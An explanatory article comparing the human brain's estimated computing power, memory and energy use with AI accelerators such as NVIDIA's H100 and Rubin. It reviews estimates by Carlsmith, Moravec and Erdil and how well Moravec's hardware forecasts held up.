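# Computers and brains compared: computing power, energy and robotics

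## What does it mean for a computer to match a brain?

A human brain is living tissue that signals with electrical pulses and chemicals, while a computer switches currents in silicon, but both take in information, store it and act on it. Engineers and forecasters have therefore long tried to work out how much computing power it would take to do a brain's work. Some want the figure to predict when artificial intelligence (AI) will do what people do. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) uses it to estimate how many minds the world's hardware could run. The result depends heavily on whether one compares amounts of arithmetic, amounts of energy or performance at a particular task.

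### The brain in numbers

The parts of the brain that matter most here are neurons, cells that specialise in sending and receiving signals. A neuron fires by letting charged atoms rush through its membrane, which produces a brief electrical pulse, or spike. The spike travels down a fibre to the synapses, the junctions with other neurons, where it can trigger the release of chemicals that cross a thin gap and slightly raise or lower the receiving neuron's voltage. If enough of these signals raise the voltage past a threshold, the receiving neuron fires too. Neuroscientists call the usual size of the effect at a given synapse its synaptic weight. Weights change with past activity in both neurons, and much of learning consists of such changes.

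The human brain is usually said to have 86 billion neurons. *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) traces that number to a 2009 study of four male brains and calculates that a sample of four can only place the average between 73 and 99 billion. Another group used the same technique on five female brains, and its data imply 61 to 73 billion. Nobody has a good explanation for the gap. The dispute is minor for a comparison with computers, because the number of synapses is much less certain than the number of neurons. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) gives 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron and a total of 10^14 to 10^15, a tenfold range.

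Neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, but on average they fire far less often. Carlsmith settles on an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes (firings) per second, giving most weight to evidence about energy. By one calculation he cites, an average of 1.8 spikes per second would take more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025), a review of brain-inspired computing, uses 0.7. Multiplying 0.7 by the number of synapses gives roughly 70 trillion to 700 trillion synaptic events per second, where a synaptic event is one signal crossing one synapse.

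The brain uses about 20 watts, and Wang (2026) points out in *How does the brain do more with less energy?* that this covers perception, memory, learning, thinking and movement together. The figure is approximate, and some authors put it as low as 12 watts. Olin-Ammentorp puts the whole brain's storage at 59 to 590 terabytes, using an estimate that the strength of a synapse carries about 4.7 bits.

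### A chip in the same terms

An accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of neural networks, the programs behind most current AI. The most familiar kind is the graphics processor, or GPU. Manufacturers rate accelerators in FLOP/s, the number of floating-point operations the chip performs each second. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on two numbers that the machine writes as a string of digits and an exponent, much like scientific notation.

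People convert synaptic events to FLOPs by counting the arithmetic needed to model them. Suppose an artificial neuron receives the value 0.5 through a connection whose weight is 0.8. The chip multiplies the two to get 0.4, then adds this to a running total of, say, 1.2 to get 1.6. This multiply-add counts as two FLOPs. At a biological synapse, a spike either arrives or doesn't, so there is nothing to multiply. When a spike arrives, it shifts the receiving cell's voltage by the synapse's weight. In the simplest model, a synaptic event is therefore one addition, or one FLOP.

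The model leaves out a lot. Real synapses release their chemicals partly by chance, and the exact timing of signals and the chemistry around the cell can both matter. Olin-Ammentorp calls the comparison with a multiplication "undoubtedly reductive" but uses it anyway, because modern AI relies on the same simplification. Brains do no floating-point arithmetic, as *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* stresses, so any FLOP/s figure for a brain expresses its activity as an equivalent amount of computer arithmetic.

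The American chip designer NVIDIA lists its H100 accelerator at 3,958 trillion FLOP/s for numbers stored in 8 bits, about the precision that Carlsmith guesses would be enough for a synaptic event. According to a footnote in NVIDIA's datasheet, that figure assumes a shortcut for networks in which many values are zero. The peak for ordinary use is half as high, about 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s. The chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, moves data between memory and processor at 3.35 terabytes per second (its memory bandwidth) and draws up to 700 watts.

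The company's 2026 model, Rubin, is faster on every measure and uses more power. NVIDIA puts 40,000 of them in a 100-megawatt data centre, or 2,500 watts each, including a share of the power used by everything else on the site. Shilov, writing for the technology site Tom's Hardware, reported 2,300 watts for the chip alone.

| | Human brain | NVIDIA H100 | NVIDIA Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic steps per second | 7 × 10^13 to 7 × 10^14 synaptic events | 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s (8-bit, peak) | 1.75 × 10^16 FLOP/s (8-bit, peak) |
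| Memory | 59 to 590 terabytes | 80 gigabytes | 288 gigabytes |
| Memory bandwidth | no separate memory to read | 3.35 terabytes per second | 19.2 terabytes per second |
| Power | about 20 watts | up to 700 watts | about 2,500 watts, site included |

Memory bandwidth often determines how much of a chip's rated speed a program can use. In the time the H100 takes to fetch one 8-bit weight from its main memory, it could perform about 590 operations. Unless the program uses each weight it fetches several hundred times, most of the arithmetic units sit idle. A brain doesn't need to fetch weights from a separate memory, because each synapse both stores a weight and applies it.

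### Three questions inside "parity"

People who say that machines have matched the brain may mean hardware parity, which a machine has when its operations per second fall within the plausible range for the human brain. By the table's figures, a single H100 has hardware parity if a synaptic event is worth only one or two FLOPs. Even then, it holds roughly 700 to 7,000 times less information than Olin-Ammentorp estimates the brain does, so parity in FLOP/s doesn't imply parity in memory. Carlsmith estimates how much arithmetic would be enough to match the brain if memory and bandwidth were adequate, and he warns against inferring from his figures which actual computers could do so.

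The claim might instead concern energy, where brains have the advantage. Frontier, the fastest supercomputer when *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* appeared, performed 1.685 × 10^18 FLOP/s, more than a thousand times Carlsmith's best guess of 10^15 FLOP/s for what a brain's work requires. But it drew 21 megawatts, as much power as a million brains.

The claim might instead be about task parity, which means that a machine does a given task as well as a competent person. Such a claim makes sense only if the task is named. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, shows that a machine can reach task parity with far less computing power than hardware parity would require. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, rated its specialised chess chips at the equivalent of 3 million MIPS (millions of instructions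 per second). That is about 3% of the 100 million MIPS he estimated for a whole human brain by scaling up from the retina. For tasks other than chess, he rated the same machine at about 1,000 MIPS.

Moravec took the result as support for his estimate, arguing that Kasparov could plausibly apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess because it is so unlike anything brains evolved to do. That may be true, but nobody has measured the fraction, and a different fraction would have fitted a different estimate equally well.

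"Matching" a brain is hard to define, even if we compare only arithmetic. Carlsmith likens the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only bridge available to study is steel. Asking how many bricks are "equivalent" to the steel bridge is unhelpful. We can sensibly ask how many bricks would be enough to carry the same traffic, though the answer won't tell us the smallest number that would do. Similarly, Carlsmith estimates how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform the brain's tasks, given the right software, whether or not the computer works as the brain does.

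Copying the brain's own mechanism takes much more computing power. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) considers a simulation of moderate complexity, which divides every neuron into five compartments and calculates the electrical behaviour of each. Simulating a human brain this way would need a cluster close in capability to Colossus, the data centre of the AI company xAI. The hardware needed to match one brain is therefore either a single chip or one of the largest computing sites in the world, depending on what "match" means.

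### Why forecasters ask, and the basic objection

Moravec, a roboticist, wanted to predict when computers would match the human brain. He argued that AI improves at about the pace at which its researchers get faster machines, and he drew much of his evidence from computer vision. Programs running at 1 MIPS could track a white line, those at 10 MIPS could follow complicated grey patches, and those at 100 MIPS could follow roads. He used the same idea to explain why the field had disappointed so many people. From 1960 to 1990 computers in general became vastly more powerful, but the machines that AI researchers could afford stayed at around 1 MIPS, which he compared to the brainpower of an insect.

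If hardware is what holds AI back, human-level AI should arrive at roughly the same time as brain-scale hardware. Moravec extrapolated the hardware trend and predicted that cheap machines would reach this scale in the 2020s. Price mattered to his argument because nobody would tie up a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one person. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil made similar forecasts. The funder Open Philanthropy commissioned Carlsmith's report as part of an effort to predict when advanced AI might arrive.

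Hardware can't do what a brain does without the right software. The tiny worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. A simulation of its nervous system would fit easily in the memory of one modern GPU, according to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. Yet when Carlsmith wrote in 2020, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations. The obstacle was that researchers did not know enough about what the neurons do, rather than a lack of computing power.

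For the AI systems now in use, the objection is more specific and concerns the difference between training and inference. Training sets a network's weights by repeatedly running it on data and adjusting them, while inference is running the finished network. Training takes far more computation. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image-recognition program. Classifying one picture takes about 10^10 FLOPs, while training the program took about 10^19, a billion times as many. A chip that sustained 10^15 FLOP/s would classify the picture in a hundredth of a millisecond but need nearly three hours to train the program, which is small by current standards. A computer fast enough to run a humanlike system might therefore be far too slow to train one, and training would also require data.

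A person learns while working and can use what she has learned at once, so it is hard to say whether a brain should be compared with what a computer system uses during training or what it uses when it runs afterwards.

Moravec and Kurzweil both knew about the software problem, and Moravec had a partial reply to it. He observed that the best vision programs at 1 MIPS were hand-crafted by experts, but at 100 MIPS, programs that adjusted themselves by learning did better. With more computing power, learning had replaced some of the programmers' work. Training does the same on a larger scale, turning computation and data into software that nobody would know how to write. I think this weakens the software objection considerably, but it leaves open how much training a humanlike system needs and whether suitable data exist for every task. Without knowing both, a date for the hardware is at best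 the earliest date the AI could arrive.

### What goes on each side of the scale

Training also gives machines an advantage that has no counterpart in biology. Moravec noted that animals learn individually, whereas what one robot learns can be copied to others, so every customer's copy of a program is "born" fully educated. Machines can also be faster and larger. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, while a chip carries out each step in far less than a millionth of a second. A data centre can hold 40,000 accelerators, while a brain has to fit inside a skull.

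Computers also have disadvantages in energy use and physical ability. That 100-megawatt data centre draws as much power as five million brains. Much human work also requires hands, balance and a portable power supply. Moravec himself expected locomotion and hand-eye coordination to be among the last human abilities that machines would equal. The value of a computer's speed, size and ease of copying therefore depends on the job, particularly on whether it involves handling objects.

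## How many operations per second does the brain perform?

No instrument can directly measure a brain's operations per second, so researchers estimate the figure by converting from something they can count. Moravec started with a part of the nervous system whose job a computer program could already do, while most others start with the number of signals crossing synapses. Both methods rely on conversions that are partly guesswork.

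### Scaling up from the retina

The retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, is a good starting point because scientists know roughly what it does, which isn't true of most of the brain. In *Brains, Eyes and Computers* (1998), Moravec says it has about 100 million neurons in a sheet less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. Its output leaves through the million fibres of the optic nerve, each of which signals differences in light within one small patch of the image. Moravec therefore treats the retina as detecting edges or motion a million times per image, at about ten images per second.

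Robot vision programs of the time took about 100 instructions to make one such detection. The rest is multiplication:

- 1 million detections × 100 instructions = 10^8 instructions per image
- 10^8 instructions × 10 images per second = 10^9 instructions per second for the retina
- 10^9 instructions per second × 100,000 = 10^14 instructions per second for the brain

The 100,000 is Moravec's ratio of the brain's size to the retina's, and it is the least reliable number in the derivation. By his own figures, the brain has 100 billion neurons and the retina 100 million, so scaling by neurons would have given a factor of only 1,000 and an estimate of 10^12 operations per second. According to Carlsmith's summary of his research, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), the factor ranges from 1,000 to a million, depending on whether one compares mass,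 volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. Moravec's figure for the retina is therefore compatible with 10^12 to 10^15 operations per second for the brain.

The figure for the retina is doubtful too. A retina can also anticipate motion, signal that an expected stimulus is missing and adapt to different lighting. Carlsmith estimated that neural networks trained to predict the firing of the retina's output cells would need 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s to cover a whole retina, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. Scaling this up gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s for the brain. He gives this estimate little weight because nobody has shown that the retina's job needs networks that large. Still, the retina is one of the best-understood parts of the nervous system, and if estimates for it differ this much, estimates for the rest are unlikely to be precise.

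Divided among 100 billion neurons, Moravec's figure comes to 1,000 instructions per second for each, which he thought was probably too few to simulate a real neuron. He had in mind efficient programs that reproduce what a group of about a thousand neurons does as a whole, without modelling each neuron.

### Counting signals at synapses

The more common approach multiplies the number of synapses by the average firing rate and by the number of arithmetic operations each synaptic event counts as. *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024), written for the research organisation Epoch AI, assumes 10^14 synapses that each transmit 1 to 100 signals per second. It treats each signal as roughly one multiply-add, which gives 10^14 to 10^16 FLOP/s. Counting the multiplication and the addition separately would double both ends of the range, a small difference for an estimate this rough.

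The firing rate matters far more. The top of Erdil's range requires neurons to fire an average of 100 times per second, which would take more energy than the brain has. One energy-based study that Carlsmith cites puts the average in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, at 0.16 spikes per second. The same study estimates that an average of 13 spikes per second would take more energy than the whole body uses. Direct recordings often show higher rates, but they may over-represent the most active cells. One estimate is that more than 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex fire so rarely that recordings may miss them.

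Carlsmith estimates that the brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and that its neurons fire 0.1 to 1 times per second on average, which gives 10^13 to 10^15 synaptic events per second. With Erdil's count of 10^14 synapses, those firing rates are consistent with only the bottom of Erdil's range.

The amount of arithmetic per event is harder to estimate. The simplest choice is one addition, but channels in the receiving cell's membrane take time to open and close. Sarpeshkar, whose 2010 estimate Carlsmith reviews, allowed 40 FLOPs to follow this process over 20 milliseconds. Carlsmith uses 100 FLOPs per event as his higher figure, to leave room for complications he may have missed.

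Some simulations also update every synapse at every tick of a simulated clock, whether or not a signal has arrived. With 1,000 ticks per second, the computer updates each synapse 1,000 times in the time a real one might receive one signal. The table shows how much these choices matter, assuming 10^14 synapses. With 10^15, every entry would be ten times higher.

| Average signals per synapse | 1 FLOP each | 100 FLOPs each |
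|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per second | 10^13 FLOP/s | 10^15 FLOP/s |
| 1 per second | 10^14 FLOP/s | 10^16 FLOP/s |
| 10 per second | 10^15 FLOP/s | 10^17 FLOP/s |
| 100 per second | 10^16 FLOP/s | 10^18 FLOP/s |
| Any rate, with 1,000 clock updates per second | 10^17 FLOP/s | 10^19 FLOP/s |

Carlsmith lists nine earlier estimates of this type, published between 1989 and 2017, that range from about 10^12 to 10^17 operations per second. Most of the spread comes from different synapse counts and firing rates. Where the estimates agree, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all count synaptic events and would all be unreliable if such counts were a poor guide to what the brain does.

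### What would be enough?

Carlsmith estimates how many operations per second would be enough to match the brain, not how many the brain "equals". He draws on conversations with more than 30 experts and compares four methods, one of which sets an upper bound based on the brain's energy use.

He gives most weight to what he calls the mechanistic method, which estimates the computing power needed to model the brain's parts in just enough detail to reproduce its abilities. He reasons that a process inside a cell can affect performance only by changing the signals the cell sends to other cells, so a model that gets those signals right can leave out everything else. He then adds up the computing power needed for ordinary signalling between neurons, for learning and for any other signals.

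At 1 to 100 FLOPs per event, simulating the synapses takes 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. The simulation must also compute when each neuron fires. Neurons may need about as many updates as synapses, even though synapses outnumber them by at least a thousand to one, because a synapse needs computation only when a signal arrives, while every neuron may need checking a thousand times per second. The computation needed for the neurons therefore depends on how one models them. Carlsmith works through five options, assuming 100 billion neurons.

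| Model of a neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Simple unit from an AI network, updated every 10 milliseconds | 100 | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich's simplified spiking neuron | 13,000 | 10^15 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley equations for the flow of charged atoms through the membrane | 1.2 million | 10^17 |
| Deep network trained to imitate a detailed model of a cortical neuron | 2 × 10^10 | 2 × 10^21 |
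| The detailed model itself (very rough) | 10^13 | 10^24 |

He takes Izhikevich's model as a reasonable default because it reproduces many firing patterns of real neurons with little computation. He considers the Hodgkin-Huxley equations more detailed than necessary and uses them for his high-end figure. This again gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

The functional method, like Moravec's, involves finding a program that does the job of one part of the brain and scaling up to the whole brain. Besides the retina, Carlsmith applies it to the visual cortex, which processes signals from the eyes. The image-recognition network EfficientNet-B2 takes about 10^9 FLOPs to classify a picture, so classifying ten pictures per second, roughly a person's pace, takes about 10^10 FLOP/s.

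He then has to guess two numbers that nobody has measured. His middle guess is that 1% of the visual cortex, or 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain's neurons, does comparable work. He also guesses that the network would need 100 times more computation to recognise images as well as a person. Multiplying 10^10 by 100 and dividing by that share of the brain's neurons gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s. Other guesses give results from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. He calls his inputs "very made-up" and treats the result as weak evidence that 10^17 is not much too low.

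The communication method estimates the brain's computing power from how quickly it moves information, since computing units sit idle if data can't reach them. Christiano, an adviser to the project, loosely estimated that the brain moves information no better than the V100, a GPU of the time, which would suggest 10^14 FLOP/s or less. The research group AI Impacts arrived at 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s by assuming that brains have the same ratio of computation to communication as supercomputers. Carlsmith hasn't vetted either estimate and discusses the method mainly to encourage further work.

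Carlsmith concludes that 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s is a plausible range for the computing power enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain. He thinks 10^15 is more likely than not to be enough, and puts the chance that more than 10^21 is needed at under 10%. None of these figures is a minimum. Carlsmith is a philosopher by training and presents the numbers as back-of-the-envelope calculations. He also warns that the way he found his experts probably favoured people sympathetic to lower figures.

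### The case for a higher figure

The most serious challenge to the range concerns dendrites, the branching fibres through which a neuron receives most of its signals. Signals that arrive together on the same branch can interact, and a branch can produce spikes of its own. In one set of recordings from live animals, dendrites spiked five to ten times as often as cell bodies. The simplest models leave this out and treat dendrites as only passing signals to the cell body, which adds them up.

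Carlsmith relays an argument from Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, that the shape of a neuron limits how much computation its dendrites can add. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs. A model without dendrites adds them up and applies one non-linear step (an operation whose output isn't simply proportional to its input) to the total. If that step takes 10 FLOPs, the model needs 1,010 FLOPs. If the neuron instead has ten branches, each of which adds up 100 inputs and applies its own non-linear step before the cell body combines the results, the total rises only to 1,120. A branching tree can't have more non-linear steps than inputs, so even the most elaborate version needs only about 11 times as many FLOPs as the simplest.

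However, this argument depends on every input requiring one FLOP at every time step. If inputs require computation only when a signal arrives, but branches need updating every millisecond, dendrites could multiply the total by 100 or even 1,000.

A 2020 preprint by Beniaguev and colleagues is the main evidence that dendrites could require so much computation. They fed random inputs to a detailed computer model of a large neuron from the cortex and trained artificial networks to predict its output to the millisecond, which required a network with seven layers. When they removed the effect of NMDA receptors, which respond slowly to incoming signals, a network with a single hidden layer was enough. By Carlsmith's calculation, running the seven-layer network for every neuron would take 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, two million times his best guess for the whole brain.

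There are good reasons to doubt that figure. The network imitated a simulation rather than a living neuron, and nobody knows how closely random inputs resemble what a neuron receives in a working brain. Beniaguev and colleagues also thought that a smaller network might be enough. Their seven-layer network already ran about 2,000 times faster than the simulation.

A system can also be hard to predict without being good at computing. Carlsmith points out that forecasting a hurricane may take a supercomputer, but a hurricane can't do the tasks a supercomputer can. The preprint proposes a more direct test in which a living cortical neuron is taught a task that a seven-layer network can do, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence for the high figure, though Christiano doubts that a single neuron could learn such a task.

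Learning is another large source of uncertainty, because neuroscientists don't agree on how the brain adjusts its synapses. Simple rules, which strengthen or weaken a synapse according to the activity on both sides of it, take perhaps 3 to 5 FLOPs per update. If the brain learns by something like the method that trains AI networks, learning would roughly double the computation needed to run it. In some more complex models, each synapse has several variables that change at different speeds, which helps protect old memories from new ones. These models might take 2 to 30 times as much computation as a model with one variable per synapse.

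All of these fit within 100 FLOPs per synaptic event. Kording, one of the neuroscientists Carlsmith consulted, argued for a higher estimate because the brain may also tune its ion channels, the pores in a neuron's membrane, and there are far more of these than synapses. Some learning is slow enough to need very little computation. In adult mice, for example, only 3% to 5% of the tiny spines on dendrites appeared or disappeared over two weeks.

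Neurons also send slower chemical signals, and other brain cells, called glia, may process information. Carlsmith doubts that these add much computation. For example, neuropeptides, one class of signalling molecules, drift to whole groups of cells, and it may take about 400 spikes to release a single packet of them.

### What detailed simulations cost

Estimates from people who simulate brains are often far higher than Carlsmith's. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom listed the computing power needed to emulate a human brain at different levels of detail. Their figures range from 10^15 FLOP/s for a model of whole populations of neurons to 10^43 FLOP/s for one that follows the random behaviour of single molecules. In an informal poll at a workshop on the subject, most participants seemed to favour a level of detail that would need between 10^18 and 10^25 FLOP/s. The neuroscientist Henry Markram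 has given figures of 10^18 FLOP/s for a very detailed simulation and about 4 × 10^29 FLOP/s for a molecular one that runs in real time.

These figures are estimates of the computing power needed to simulate a brain at a given level of detail, but they aren't evidence that a machine needs that detail to do what a brain does. Memory may be a bigger obstacle to such a simulation than FLOP/s. Izhikevich ran a large simulation but didn't have the 10,000 terabytes of memory needed to store the strengths of its synapses, so his program had to regenerate the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step.

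*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (Ma and Guo, 2025), a preprint, gives a more recent high estimate of the brain's computing power, up to 6.24 × 10^18 FLOP/s. Ma and Guo propose that the brain consists of "neural spheres", groups of neurons arranged to use as little energy as possible. They simulated very small spheres, many with only five or ten neurons, and found long repeating patterns of activity that depended on the starting conditions. They suggest that the brain stores information in such patterns, and extrapolate from there to the whole brain. One way of converting the result to arithmetic operations gives 1.72 × 10^18 FLOP/s, and another gives 6.24 × 10^18.

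That is a long way to extrapolate from a few neurons, and the simulations don't show that real brains store information this way. Ma and Guo cite as support that their figure would put the brain close to the physical limit on energy efficiency. But they calculate the limit from the same figure, so a lower estimate would have made the brain look less efficient. Even if they were right about the brain's maximum capacity, a machine might need less to do the same tasks.

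### The case for a lower figure

Carlsmith finds the arguments for going below his range stronger than those for going above it. One argument for a lower figure is that the brain is noisy. Some synapses release their chemicals for fewer than one spike in ten, and random processes constantly shift the timing of spikes. When Izhikevich and Edelman changed one spike out of millions in a simulated network, the whole pattern of firing was different within half a second. Since real brains cope with such disturbances all the time, they probably don't depend on the exact timing of most spikes. If so, a model could track average firing rates and do fewer calculations. There are exceptions, such as the barn owl, which uses precisely timed spikes to locate sounds.

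Neurons may also be more redundant than their number suggests. In crabs and their relatives, about 30 neurons produce the rhythms that control the stomach muscles. Researchers simulated more than 20 million versions of a simplified three-neuron circuit and found that very different settings could produce much the same rhythm. If the rhythm is all that matters, a program could generate it without modelling neurons. Marder, an expert on this circuit, cautions that its biological machinery also helps it switch smoothly between modes of operation, which most models can't reproduce.

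Similarly, one of the locust's neurons helps it avoid collisions, and the electrical processes inside that cell seem to amount to a logarithm, a multiplication and an addition. Simulating the cell in detail would take a lot of computation, but a program could do those three operations directly.

Machines can also skip work that brains have to do. Some of the molecular machinery at a synapse may be there only to keep the synapse's strength steady, whereas a chip stores that strength as a number. Brains are made of slow, unreliable parts that grow from a limited genome, and evolution could never start over with a new design. Many tasks, such as tying a shoelace, require little learning once a person knows how to do them. A machine that only runs a finished program can therefore leave out most of the computation needed for learning, although training the machine still requires it.

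Counting the activity of a system's parts tends to overstate the system's computing power. A single FLOP on a chip consists of many simpler logical steps, so counting each step as a FLOP would greatly overstate the chip's computing power. Counting every synaptic event as at least one FLOP may overstate the brain's computing power in the same way.

### Facts and levels of detail

Better instruments could settle part of this disagreement. The number of synapses is uncertain by a factor of ten, and so is the average firing rate, even within Carlsmith's range. Researchers also don't know whether dendrites in a living brain often receive the patterns of input that make them behave in complex ways, because nobody can yet record from all of a neuron's synapses at once.

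The much larger gap between 10^15 and 10^43 mostly reflects the level of detail being modelled. Both figures could be correct for the same brain, because the first is the number of operations per second needed to model populations of neurons and the second is the number needed to model molecules.

If the aim is only to perform the brain's tasks, how much detail a model needs is a factual question. In principle, researchers could answer it by leaving out a detail and testing whether the model still performed as well. In practice they can't, because they don't know what most of the brain's circuits are for, and collecting more data might not be enough to find out. In 2017, Jonas and Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated 6502 microprocessor, in which they could observe and change anything. The methods revealed interesting structure but did not meaningfully explain how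 the chip processes information.

Some experts therefore accept a simple model until evidence shows that it leaves out something important, while others assume that the biological detail matters until shown otherwise. Simple models are better supported for predicting how much computing power machines need, because artificial networks built from very simple units already perform complex tasks. More realistic models of neurons had no comparable practical success when Carlsmith reviewed them. When copying a particular brain, it is safer to assume that the detail matters, since an error could change how the copy behaves.

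## Have computers reached the brain's capacity, and what did that bring?

A single accelerator now performs as many operations per second as the brain's work plausibly requires, but it has only a tiny fraction of the brain's storage. The table compares the two on operations, memory, bandwidth and training. It also includes NVIDIA's 2026 rack, a cabinet that links 72 Rubin accelerators into one machine, and Grok 4, an xAI language model with the largest training run known to Epoch AI.

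| | Human brain | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per second | 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s plausibly enough | H100: 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s; Rubin: 1.75 × 10^16; rack: 1.26 × 10^18 |
| Memory | 59 to 590 terabytes | H100: 80 gigabytes; Rubin: 288 gigabytes; rack: 20.7 terabytes |
| Weights used or read per second | 41 to 413 terabytes, used in place | H100: 3.35 terabytes; Rubin: 19.2; rack: 1,400 |
| Training | 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP by age 30 | Grok 4: about 5 × 10^26 FLOP |

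### Plenty of arithmetic, too little memory

Carlsmith thinks 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, and an H100 has about twice that. Six Rubins together pass the top of his range. The Anthropic-Amazon data centre at New Carlisle has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI. At the H100's peak rating, which real programs don't reach, that comes to 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP/s, more than the 10^21 that Carlsmith thinks very likely to be enough.

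Memory has lagged far behind computing power. Among the 170 accelerators Olin-Ammentorp surveyed, the most memory on any one was 288 gigabytes, 200 to 2,000 times less than he estimates the brain's synapses hold. Rubin also has 288 gigabytes, and a whole rack has 20.7 terabytes of fast memory. The rack's ordinary processors can have up to 54 terabytes more, which would bring the total slightly above the low end of the brain's range. Holding the brain's weights in fast memory alone would take between 3 and 29 racks, which would have thousands of times more FLOP/s than Carlsmith's best guess for the brain.

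A machine may not need that much memory. The largest language models have a trillion or more weights, perhaps a hundredth of the brain's synapse count, and they already do a good deal of people's written work. But the estimate for the brain could be too low, because it covers only the information in the shape of each synapse's receiving spine and leaves out properties such as how reliably the synapse releases its chemicals.

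The bandwidth figure for the brain is the amount of weight data its synapses apply each second if neurons fire 0.7 times per second on average. One Rubin reads memory too slowly to match that figure, but a rack is fast enough. A Rubin can read its entire memory about 67 times per second, so any group of Rubins large enough to hold the brain's weights could read them all far more often than synapses fire, if the links between chips were fast enough. Reading weights also takes energy, which operators spread over many users by batching their requests.

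### A lifetime of training

Erdil estimates the brain's training computation by multiplying its computing speed by a billion seconds, roughly the first 30 years of life. At 10^14 to 10^16 FLOP/s, this gives 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP. Grok 4's training took 50 to 5,000 times as much, and Epoch AI has identified 33 models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. The computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold per year since 2020, so newer models whose developers haven't disclosed enough for an estimate may well have used more than Grok 4.

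Starting the count at birth assumes that evolution didn't train the brain in advance. Erdil argues that the genome is too small for that, since it holds less than a gigabyte, while 100 trillion synapses at one byte each would take up 100 terabytes. Genes therefore can't store the brain's weights, but they can specify its general layout, its learning rules and some basic instincts. Moravec also noted in 1998 that an insect's genome, at a few hundred million bits, is large enough to specify the connections of its hundred thousand neurons, while the human genome has only a few billion bits for 100 billion neurons.

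This is a good argument that people learn most of their weights after birth. Evolution may still have contributed a lot, because a good layout and learning rule could save an enormous amount of training.

### How Moravec's forecast turned out

Moravec expected home computers costing about $1,000 to reach brain-scale speed, 100 million MIPS, before 2030. According to Carlsmith, NVIDIA's V100 accelerator offered about 10^14 FLOP/s for about $10,000 by 2020, which is Moravec's speed at ten times his price. Epoch AI reports that the price of computation was halving about every 2.5 years at that time. At that rate, $1,000 would buy the same speed by around the end of 2028.

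An accelerator, like Deep Blue's chess chips, reaches its rated speed only on certain kinds of work. Neural networks consist mostly of arithmetic that accelerators do well, so for AI the specialised rating is the relevant one. His forecast of speed and price was remarkably good for one made three decades ahead.

Moravec's forecast for memory was much less accurate. He estimated the brain's memory at 100 terabytes and expected computers' memory to keep pace with their speed, because they had always had about one megabyte per MIPS. Accelerators have far less memory for their speed. A Rubin has one byte for about every 60,000 operations it can perform per second. Moravec had warned that machines with too little memory for their speed seem fast but can run only small programs.

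He also underestimated how much computing power training would need. He suggested that factories might train robots on supercomputers with 1,000 times the power of the computer inside each robot. The New Carlisle site has about 700,000 times the power of one H100.

Moravec also inferred that machines would equal people at locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction within about half a century, or by the late 2040s. That deadline is still two decades away, and the hardware forecast can't count as evidence for his separate forecast about robots. He estimated that finding three-dimensional objects in clutter takes 10,000 MIPS, and a V100 had 10,000 times that in 2020. If computing power had been the only obstacle, robots could have done that task long ago. Yet when Erdil wrote in 2024, chatbots that spoke fluent English had arrived well before autonomous robots.

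### Does the brain have better algorithms?

Erdil attributes any difference in performance between two systems to computation, data or algorithms. He argues that leading AI systems match or exceed the brain in computation and use far more data, so with equally good algorithms they should outperform people at everything. People still do better at some tasks, so he concludes that the brain must have better algorithms for those tasks.

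He doesn't think the brain's algorithms are better at every task. Many language models can read 50,000 words in ten seconds and then answer complex questions about them fairly accurately, which no person can do. He thinks the brain is better at some tasks because evolution had longer to optimise it for them.

The argument depends on the estimate of the brain's computing power, but it holds throughout Carlsmith's plausible range. Even at the top of that range, 10^17 FLOP/s, a brain would perform 10^26 FLOP by age 30, a fifth of Grok 4's total. At 10^21 FLOP/s it would perform 10^30 FLOP, 2,000 times Grok 4's total, and a shortage of computation could explain the whole difference. Carlsmith considers a requirement that high unlikely.

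A more serious problem is that Erdil compares a person's whole education with the training of models that learn mainly from text. Many of the tasks that machines do worst are physical. Inferring that the brain has a better algorithm for folding laundry would require knowing how much computation and data went into training robots to fold it, which Grok 4's total doesn't measure.

It is also unclear whether machines have more data. Olin-Ammentorp gives the median speed of conversation as about 200 words per minute. Someone who heard speech at that speed for a billion seconds without a break would hear 3.3 billion words. NVIDIA bases its projection of Rubin's performance on an example model that learns from 100 trillion tokens, the words and pieces of words that language models process. At two tokens per word, that is 50 trillion words, about 15,000 times as many as the person would hear.

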